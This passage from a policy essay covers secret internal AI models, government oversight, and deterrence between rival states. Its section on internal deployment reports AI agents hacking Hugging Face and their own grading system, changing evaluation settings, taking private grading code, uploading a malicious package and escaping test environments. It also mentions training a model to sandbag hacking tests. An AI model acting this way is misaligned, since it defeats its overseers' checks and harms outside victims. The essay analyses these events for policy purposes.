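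The need for defences is another reason to keep a strong model private for a while. In a September 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki called the need to build protection for infrastructure against other people's AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". On this argument, a period of private use is valuable only if the developer works on defences during it or gives access to people who will.

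Most of these reasons justify guarding the weights and the methods. A company can protect both and still tell outsiders roughly what its models can do, how much of its research they carry out and what went wrong in testing. This would answer much of Kokotajlo's objection without giving criminals a new tool. The Hiroshima argument is the exception, because the news itself helps rivals, but it is weaker once they are already racing. An announcement in 2026 that AI can speed up AI research would surprise none of them. The risk of provoking an attack is harder to dismiss, though a state that knows nothing about its rival's progress may also assume the worst.

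### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows that unreleased models can do harm outside the company that made them. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 or so agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the tests. Amodei's first essay describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them.

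The economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, and his forecast assumes that defences don't improve as quickly. Companies other than OpenAI have had such accidents too. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library from which Python programmers download code. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments over the summer.

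Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it. If OpenAI had released the models behind the Hugging Face attack, anyone could have deliberately directed a thousand agents to attack a target. But keeping a model internal does little to limit what it may do of its own accord. Internal use may even give the model more opportunities to act on its own than customers would, since the developer can run thousands of copies and use them on its own research systems.

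Anthropic has publicly accepted this, with a spokesperson telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company has sometimes held back its internal work as well. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported at the start of September that it had halted part of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Amodei later wrote, in a passage quoted by Johnson, that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Such a delay sets a company back more than postponing a launch, because it slows research as well as sales.

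The break-in also became public partly because Hugging Face, a victim outside OpenAI, could have reported it if OpenAI had not. An accident that stays inside a developer has no outside victim to report it. According to OpenAI, five of its agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. Outsiders know about that incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

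## What governments can see, demand and take over

A government that wants to know about a powerful model doesn't have to wait for the developer to disclose it. Officials can ask for briefings, test models before release, pass laws about them, buy them for the armed forces or take over the work. A deeper role gives officials more control, but they don't always hear sooner, and everyone else may hear later. Take Tern Labs, the invented company that finishes training a new model on 3 March and gives its first outside users access in September:

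| Government's role | How officials learn of Tern's model | How everyone else learns |
|---|---|---|
| Informed observer | Tern briefs them on 10 May, because it chooses to | From Tern or a leak |
| Tester before release | Tern hands over the model in August, a month before its first outside users get it | At release, or when the testers publish results |
| Regulator | From a regular report, perhaps in June | From the report, if the law makes it public |
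| Customer and partner | Tern offers them an early version, perhaps in April | Perhaps never, if the work is classified |
| Owner | From their own staff, on 3 March | When the government decides, or through leaks and spies |

The US government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements, but in 2026 it also showed how much it can hurt a company it disagrees with.

### Briefings

A government observing AI companies knows only what they choose to tell it and what its own experts and spies find out. It also needs people who can judge whether a briefing is accurate. The think tank IFP wants Congress to let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, advise senior officials directly and to give it at least $84 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day.

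IFP also recommends laws on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. Whistleblowers are especially important to a government that can't inspect anything itself, since they may be the only way it learns what a company leaves out of a briefing.

### Testing before release

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. They are voluntary, and CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly.

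President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to do three things:

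- ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order also bars using these provisions to require a licence, permit or approval for new models. An earlier draft had a 90-day window. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump put off signing it after objections from industry figures, including his former AI adviser David Sacks.

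The 30 days are counted back from a release, which limits what officials can learn about a takeoff from the order. Tern would hand over its model in August, five months after it started using the model to build a successor. If Tern never released the model, the window would not apply. Officials might hear much earlier, but only if Tern chose to ask for a ruling while the model was still in development.

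Even a test done promptly can be out of date by the time it ends. In the worked example of an intelligence explosion, the developer's software improves about fourfold between months 16 and 17, so officials who spent that month testing a model would end up with a good understanding of one far behind the developer's latest.

The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model could be excellent at AI research and still fall below it. At present this probably makes little difference, because both abilities depend heavily on writing and understanding code. But a company that wanted to avoid attention could train its research model to be bad at hacking.

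Outsiders can't check how the NSA applies the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. The order also contains no public criteria for trusted partners. The article proposes having the tests checked by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, and having the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners. An extra assessor would add a delay that is minor now but would be more serious in a takeoff that lasts months.

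There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a foreign government could learn from them which attacks American officials fear most, and a developer could train a model to pass them. It is much harder to see why the rules for companies should be secret. Yet when the administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The leading companies met officials at the White House the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished.

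### How voluntary the testing is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that this covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it disabled both models for everyone.

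Officials told Anthropic that they knew of a way around Fable's safeguards, which were meant to stop customers from using the underlying model's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one narrow case and would get similar help from other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government never published the letter or its reasons.

The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an export that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent many such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but before this directive, none was known to cover every foreigner in the world.

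The US government first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the export controls entirely. Anthropic added filters that block more hacking tasks and promised to give the government access to future models before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

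OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The administration approved a wider launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a programme is not really voluntary when companies have seen what happens to one that falls out with the government. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but Lutnick's use of the word "approve" supports its argument. The Center also worries that a president could use secret rules to favour a friendly company, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

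So the government has more power over releases than one would guess from the order. The letter may also be the best evidence of its power over internal deployment. Under export law, letting a foreign employee use controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the building. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so a similar letter could seriously disrupt a secret project, but only if the Commerce Department knew the project existed.

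The episode may make that less likely. Anthropic had said publicly how dangerous Mythos was, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought it had brought the order on itself: "eventually a government takes you at your word". Another company might decide to say less about its next model. A power to stop dangerous models gives outsiders more warning only if developers have to report them, or don't expect to suffer for reporting them voluntarily.

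### The White House Accord

After AI agents broke into other people's computers over the summer of 2026, Trump responded by asking the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, he and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

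*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up. First, they would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including checking for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and making sure models don't get into other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team would check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. Fourth, an independent board committee would receive reports from all of them.

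The accord improves on the testing framework by starting the monitoring during training, so it applies even to a model that a company never releases. But the reports go to the company's own directors, and the accord doesn't oblige anyone to pass them on. Even if Tern followed it perfectly, the board might know all about the new model in March while the government and the public knew nothing about it.

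A company that ignored the accord would break no law and pay no fine. No agency is responsible for checking the quality of the auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility. The companies may well keep most of their promises while doing so is easy. But the promises would matter most to outsiders when a company thought it was months from superintelligence, and it would then have much stronger reasons to break them.

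### What the law requires for internal models

State laws are stricter. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal deployment. Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

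Much of this oversight would still not cover a secret model. The developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. The developer also writes the summaries about internal use, which are exempt from the state's public records law. In the worked example, the software becomes 16 times as good between months 14 and 17, so two consecutive quarterly summaries could describe very different situations.

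The law also defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a developer that safely and secretly built a model far ahead of everyone else's might have little to report. California would be more likely to hear about an AI that escaped than about a company close to gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds a new requirement that large developers have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could find things that a company would leave out of its own summary, but a six-month takeoff could begin and end between two audits.

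The European Union's AI Act has the toughest penalties, but it also has the clearest gap, because its duties on the most capable general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the EU market. Companies that sell these models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes a set amount of training computation, or once they know that it will. The Act exempts research and development before a model is placed on the market, and its preamble leaves out models used purely for internal processes, so long as they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An American developer that used a secret model to design its successor could argue strongly that the Act didn't apply. The argument would be weaker if the model also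 wrote code for a product on sale in Europe.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in American and European rules from 2025. The rules are often unclear about whether they cover internal systems. They tend to require an assessment at a single point in time, although a developer may change an internal system every week. Regulators also depend on companies for the information needed to detect violations. A legislature could fix the first weakness by rewriting a definition. The other two are harder to fix because someone would have to monitor the system continuously, and a company has good reasons to keep outsiders away from its most valuable research.

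Congress could also weaken the state rules. A White House proposal, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. If Congress passed it without replacing those laws, the accord might be the main American commitment covering internal models.

### The state as a customer, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

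A government that buys a model for secret work can see how well it performs on real tasks, and may get versions that the public doesn't. The US government is trying to buy models much faster. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI on 6 June, four days after the executive order. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the memorandum gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update how they buy AI, and directs them to adopt models from several companies so that they don't depend on one. Officials with several suppliers can compare them and notice if one pulls ahead. They can also be much rougher with any single supplier, because they have others.

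The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use its software without its agreement by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

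These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the product is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. Amodei refused anyway. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, and by early March the Pentagon had formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within about a day of the government's move against Anthropic.

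The courts then disagreed with each other. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different rule, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. In August, Lin ruled that the designation in her case was unlawful and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she thought the Pentagon couldn't really believe Anthropic was a saboteur, because it had kept seeking work with the company.

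In September, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform certain national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By mid-October, Anthropic had asked all of the court's judges to reconsider the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

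The pressure was severe, but Anthropic survived it. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in a funding round that Kahn reported in June, and it went public in November. The government can cut off a company's public contracts within days, but it is much less certain that it can force the company to hand over a model or train one differently. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that this depends on exactly what the government demands, and that ambiguities in the law could help either side. Making a company deliver a product it already sells is a smaller demand than making its engineers remove the model's safeguards.

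Almost eight months passed between Hegseth's ultimatum and Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and the case still wasn't over. In a six-month takeoff, superintelligence would have arrived before the judges decided who was entitled to control it. A president who sent officials to take over a data centre might lose in court a year later, too late for the ruling to matter. The delay could also help a company that refused to comply, if officials waited for a court's permission.

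### One national project

Some people think the government should run the work itself, or at least direct it, instead of negotiating with companies. Aschenbrenner made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*. He expects the US government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a partnership in which the companies formally cooperate but officials are in charge. In his view, a start-up can't keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and nobody should trust a chief executive with a technology that could decide wars. The armed forces have a chain of command, and courts and Congress have long experience of supervising them. A combined project might also have a large enough lead to slow down when the work got dangerous.

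In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI examine what such a project would need. They find existing data centres alarmingly insecure. The buildings depend on parts from China, and a cheap attack could put a multibillion-dollar site out of action for months. Fixing this would take new sites built for security from the start and careful vetting of staff. They also worry that the project would give a few people enormous power, so they want checks on its leaders from the beginning.

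Forethought's *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, but presents much of its argument as uncertain. It argues that a single project could make security and racing either better or worse, but would clearly worsen the concentration of power.

Whether a single project would be more secure than several companies depends on what a thief needs to steal. Suppose three American companies each have a 30% chance of losing their best weights to a foreign state within a year. If the chances are independent, the state has a 66% chance of getting at least one set (1 − 0.7³). A single project would be safer even if spies tried much harder and had a 60% chance of success. But if the state gains little unless it steals from the leading company, its chance of a useful theft is 30%, and a single project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that.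 The project's weights would probably also be better than any one company's, so a successful theft would do more harm. Governments know more than companies about stopping spies, though Soviet spies still got into the Manhattan Project.

A single project would end the race among American companies but might speed up the race with China. If three equal developers combined their chips, they could run three times as many automated researchers on one line of work as any one of them could alone. With a cautious value of 0.8 for λ, progress would be 3^0.8, or about 2.4, times as fast. The project could use this speed to extend its lead, then slow down and use the time to work on safety. But China's government would see the three companies merge and might respond by merging its own. It would have no way to know whether the Americans intended to slow down once they were ahead, and the Americans might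 not have decided.

With several developers, customers can leave, staff can move to a competitor, and a government can check one company's model with another's. Merging them into one project would remove these checks on power just as its leaders gained command of both the best AI and the state's armed force. Aschenbrenner answers that constitutional checks have kept American generals from seizing power for more than two centuries, but those checks weaken once AI replaces the people who could refuse an order. Creating a single project is also much easier than splitting it up again. On balance, Forethought's argument seems stronger, at least while the government could get much of the security benefit by setting strict rules for several companies and helping them keep spies out.

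A national project would also change who gets a warning. The president's advisers would know about a new capability the day it arrived, but the government would probably not tell the public and might not tell most of Congress. Harry Truman was vice-president for almost three months in 1945 but learned what the Manhattan Project was building only after he became president, by which time Stalin had known about it for years. A secret project may therefore hide its progress better from voters than from the rival it is meant to surprise.

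### China's position and the incident hotline

China's leaders publicly favour international cooperation on AI. In July 2025 the government published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with an emphasis on sharing the technology with developing countries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece urging Trump to seek a treaty, notes that Xi Jinping had expressed interest in working together on AI governance ahead of a visit planned for September 2026.

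Official language in China about the dangers of AI has become much stronger. In November 2026 the Chinese outlet ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

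An essay in a party journal is good evidence that senior officials take the idea seriously, but weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public, some of which require security assessments. They don't cover a Chinese company that uses a model purely for its own research, much as the main duties of the EU AI Act don't cover an American company that does the same.

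Diplomacy between the United States and China has been slow. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an international meeting in 2026 at which the United States took part only at working level. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. In these, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building their own countries' AI capacity above it.

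A hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents deals with a narrower problem than a treaty. If thousands of AI agents started attacking Chinese power companies from American data centres, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether this was the start of a war or an accident like the one at Hugging Face. American officials could call to explain that a company had lost control of its agents, give technical details to help China stop them, and ask China to do the same in a future incident.

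A call to explain an accident only helps if the other government answers it and believes the explanation. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A government that had attacked deliberately would also claim that it was an accident, so the caller needs evidence, such as logs from the company's computers. American officials also have to know about the accident before they can explain it. If the agents came from a model that its developer had never released or told them about, China might discover the problem before they did.

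## Whether a sudden release would be destabilising

American officials might use a hotline to convince Beijing that an American company had suffered an accident, but that wouldn't make China feel safe about an American superintelligence. The argument's fifth premise is that suddenness is dangerous in itself. People believe this for three reasons: rivals may attack before it is too late, defenders may have no time to adapt, and markets, jobs and institutions may be unable to absorb the shock. These reasons concern different events, since a government can attack over a model it has only heard about, while a criminal needs access to it.

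### Why a rival might strike first

Preventive action means threats, sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. The argument that a fast takeoff would provoke it has four premises:

1. A state believes that a rival's superintelligence would leave it permanently subordinate.
2. It can't trust the rival's promise not to use that power.
3. It learns of the project while it can still stop or delay it.
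4. It expects an attack to cost less than subordination.

The second premise comes from a general theory of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight. War is so destructive that both sides could usually do better by agreeing on a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

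For example, suppose everything two states disagree about is worth 100 to each of them. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 20. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each side more than 30. Now suppose one of them is months away from superintelligence, which will raise its chance of winning to 95%. Fighting later will be worth only 0.05 × 100 − 20 = −15 to the other state, so it will have to accept whatever the leader offers, even if that is nothing. It is better off fighting now, unless the leader can guarantee it at least 30 permanently. The leader would promise that to avoid a war, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it had superintelligence.

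In this example, neither state misjudges the other's strength or intentions. As Fearon points out, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

A faster shift in power makes the problem worse. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make up for each year's change with a concession that year. In Fearon's model, the most the rising state can offer is everything in dispute until the shift is complete, which in a six-month takeoff is only six months' worth of concessions.

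*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It suggests that a country could reassure others by building an AI that refuses to help disempower them. But the others would need some way to verify that the AI would refuse.

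Fear of a rising rival seems to have been common in history but rarely enough to start a war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing military power, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk a war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets got the bomb, despite having a strong reason to. Philipp Fuerst argues in a doctoral dissertation that people generally overrate the danger of shifts in power, because rising states have good reason to reassure declining ones and often succeed. However, a state can reassure its neighbours about an army more easily than about software they can't see.

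The fourth premise is probably the weakest when both states have nuclear weapons. If the damage from war is 60 instead of 20 in the example, fighting now is worth −10, and subordination is the better choice. A rival would therefore look for a less damaging option than war, such as sabotaging the project.

In this argument, the harm comes from disclosure, because a rival that believes superintelligence is close may attack whether or not the belief is true. Releasing the model to everyone might even make an attack less likely, since the rival could then use it too.

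### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rivals will certainly consider sabotage, and propose to turn it into a system of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is supposed to work as follows:

1. The major powers use spies, satellites and other sources to watch one another's AI projects.
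2. They warn that they will disable any project that looks like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. The clearest sign would be a large number of AI systems designing their successors without people.
3. If a state goes ahead anyway, its rivals start with covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run. They can then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and eventually to physical strikes.
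4. Each state expects this response, so none of them makes the attempt.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, so it works only if projects stay visible and vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states could increase their ability to observe and sabotage one another to keep the system stable. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Keeping projects vulnerable conflicts with the advice to move American AI into heavily protected sites, because rivals who could not sabotage a project would have only more drastic options left.

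#### Seeing the threshold

Rivals may not know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easier to monitor than improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Spying more closely on a developer could help, but the spies could also steal its methods, so the developer would have good reason to stop them.

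Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies flag 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes research that treats the 2003 invasion of Iraq as this kind of mistake, because the Bush administration wanted to stop a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist.

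There may be no clear threshold for human-level AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the rivalry between the United States and China into four phases, from both countries pursuing human-level AI to both having it. It warns that the phases could blur together if the technology doesn't arrive at a distinct, observable moment. That would make it harder to decide when to strike, but might also make each side suspect that the other already had the technology.

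In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics including David Abecassis, who thinks automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. The paper answers that most projections are for months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. That is true if rivals notice the takeoff when it begins. If it lasts six months and they notice after five, they have one month to confirm the report, agree on a response and carry it out.

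They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. But the victim of such an attack would know about it at once, whereas a secret AI project might cross the threshold without anyone else noticing.

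#### Failed sabotage and escalation

Sabotage doesn't always achieve much. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret weapons programme.

AI projects may be easier to disrupt than either. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Sabotage could delay a project for months, but the developer might keep copies of its weights elsewhere and start again with better protection. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, relying on sabotage assumes that states can detect a level of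 progress at which stopping a project would still prevent superintelligence. With better algorithms, projects would need fewer chips, which would make them harder to detect or bomb.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it abandons it or rivals sabotage it successfully, so it might as well try, in case the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and its rivals could focus their threats on the most dangerous methods. That seems right, but then MAIM might slow a race instead of preventing one.

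Sabotage could also lead to war. A state that loses a data centre to a cyberattack may retaliate with its own cyberattack or bomb the attacker's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this risk but say it comes from the race itself, and that without agreed steps, states would attack one another with even less restraint. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

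RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a game model of a race between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the option of striking first makes the situation less stable. The model gives some support to the prediction that states will sabotage one another, but little reason to think that the result would be stable.

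#### Doubts about the prize

Rivals may not believe that superintelligence would be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise an objection by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and a country doesn't need to bomb a competitor it expects to catch. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a gap of months into an enormous lead. Whether governments attacked would depend on which view they believed, and they would have to decide before anyone knew which was right. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford also rejects the claim that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

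This suggests that states could also prevent an attack by making it survivable to come second. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers feared a surprise attack less once they had forces that could survive it. In the earlier example, the declining state has no reason to fight now if it can protect enough of its forces that the leader will always have to leave it at least 30. This protection doesn't depend on the leader's goodwill, as a promise would, but building it may take longer than the takeoff.

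### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence make the race reckless, even though it can look like the safe response to a dangerous rival. They call this an internal critique because they adopt the racers' assumptions without defending them. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

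If both assumptions are true, an American project would threaten China's and Russia's survival, and they would have good reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It could hide its progress. They think this is unlikely, because rivals can monitor energy use, supply chains and researchers.
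- Its rivals might think they could still win. But that requires a very close race, so the United States wouldn't have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. Rivals who spy successfully can copy the project and keep up, but if good security stops them, they may attack instead.

A race would also make losing control of the AI more likely, because a decisive lead probably requires very fast progress. It would make losing control more dangerous too, because the AI could defeat every army. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

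People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give payoffs for this view, which they reject. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma is a better description, because even the winner of a race would face such terrible risks. The numbers in each column below show how good each outcome is for one of the two states:

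| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is better when:

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9

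With these payoffs, the state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. But if mutual restraint were worth 2.5 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 67% confident. How much trust states need therefore depends heavily on how bad they think a race would be.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would still race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would take the 10% risk. An agreement would change this decision only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%, so Katzke and Futerman want strong verification that nobody is cheating.

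The argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence to bring world domination and thinks racing is the safe choice. It is less persuasive to a government that wants better AI for ordinary commercial or military reasons. A leader who doesn't believe humans could lose control of AI would still see a prisoner's dilemma. RAND has modelled the choice to race as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks, so two governments could choose differently given the same facts.

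### Whether defenders can adapt in time

A powerful model might do great harm even if no state attacked another over it. This argument holds only if the model makes some kind of attack much easier, attackers get it before defences are ready, and those defences depend on work that AI can't speed up as much as it speeds up the attack.

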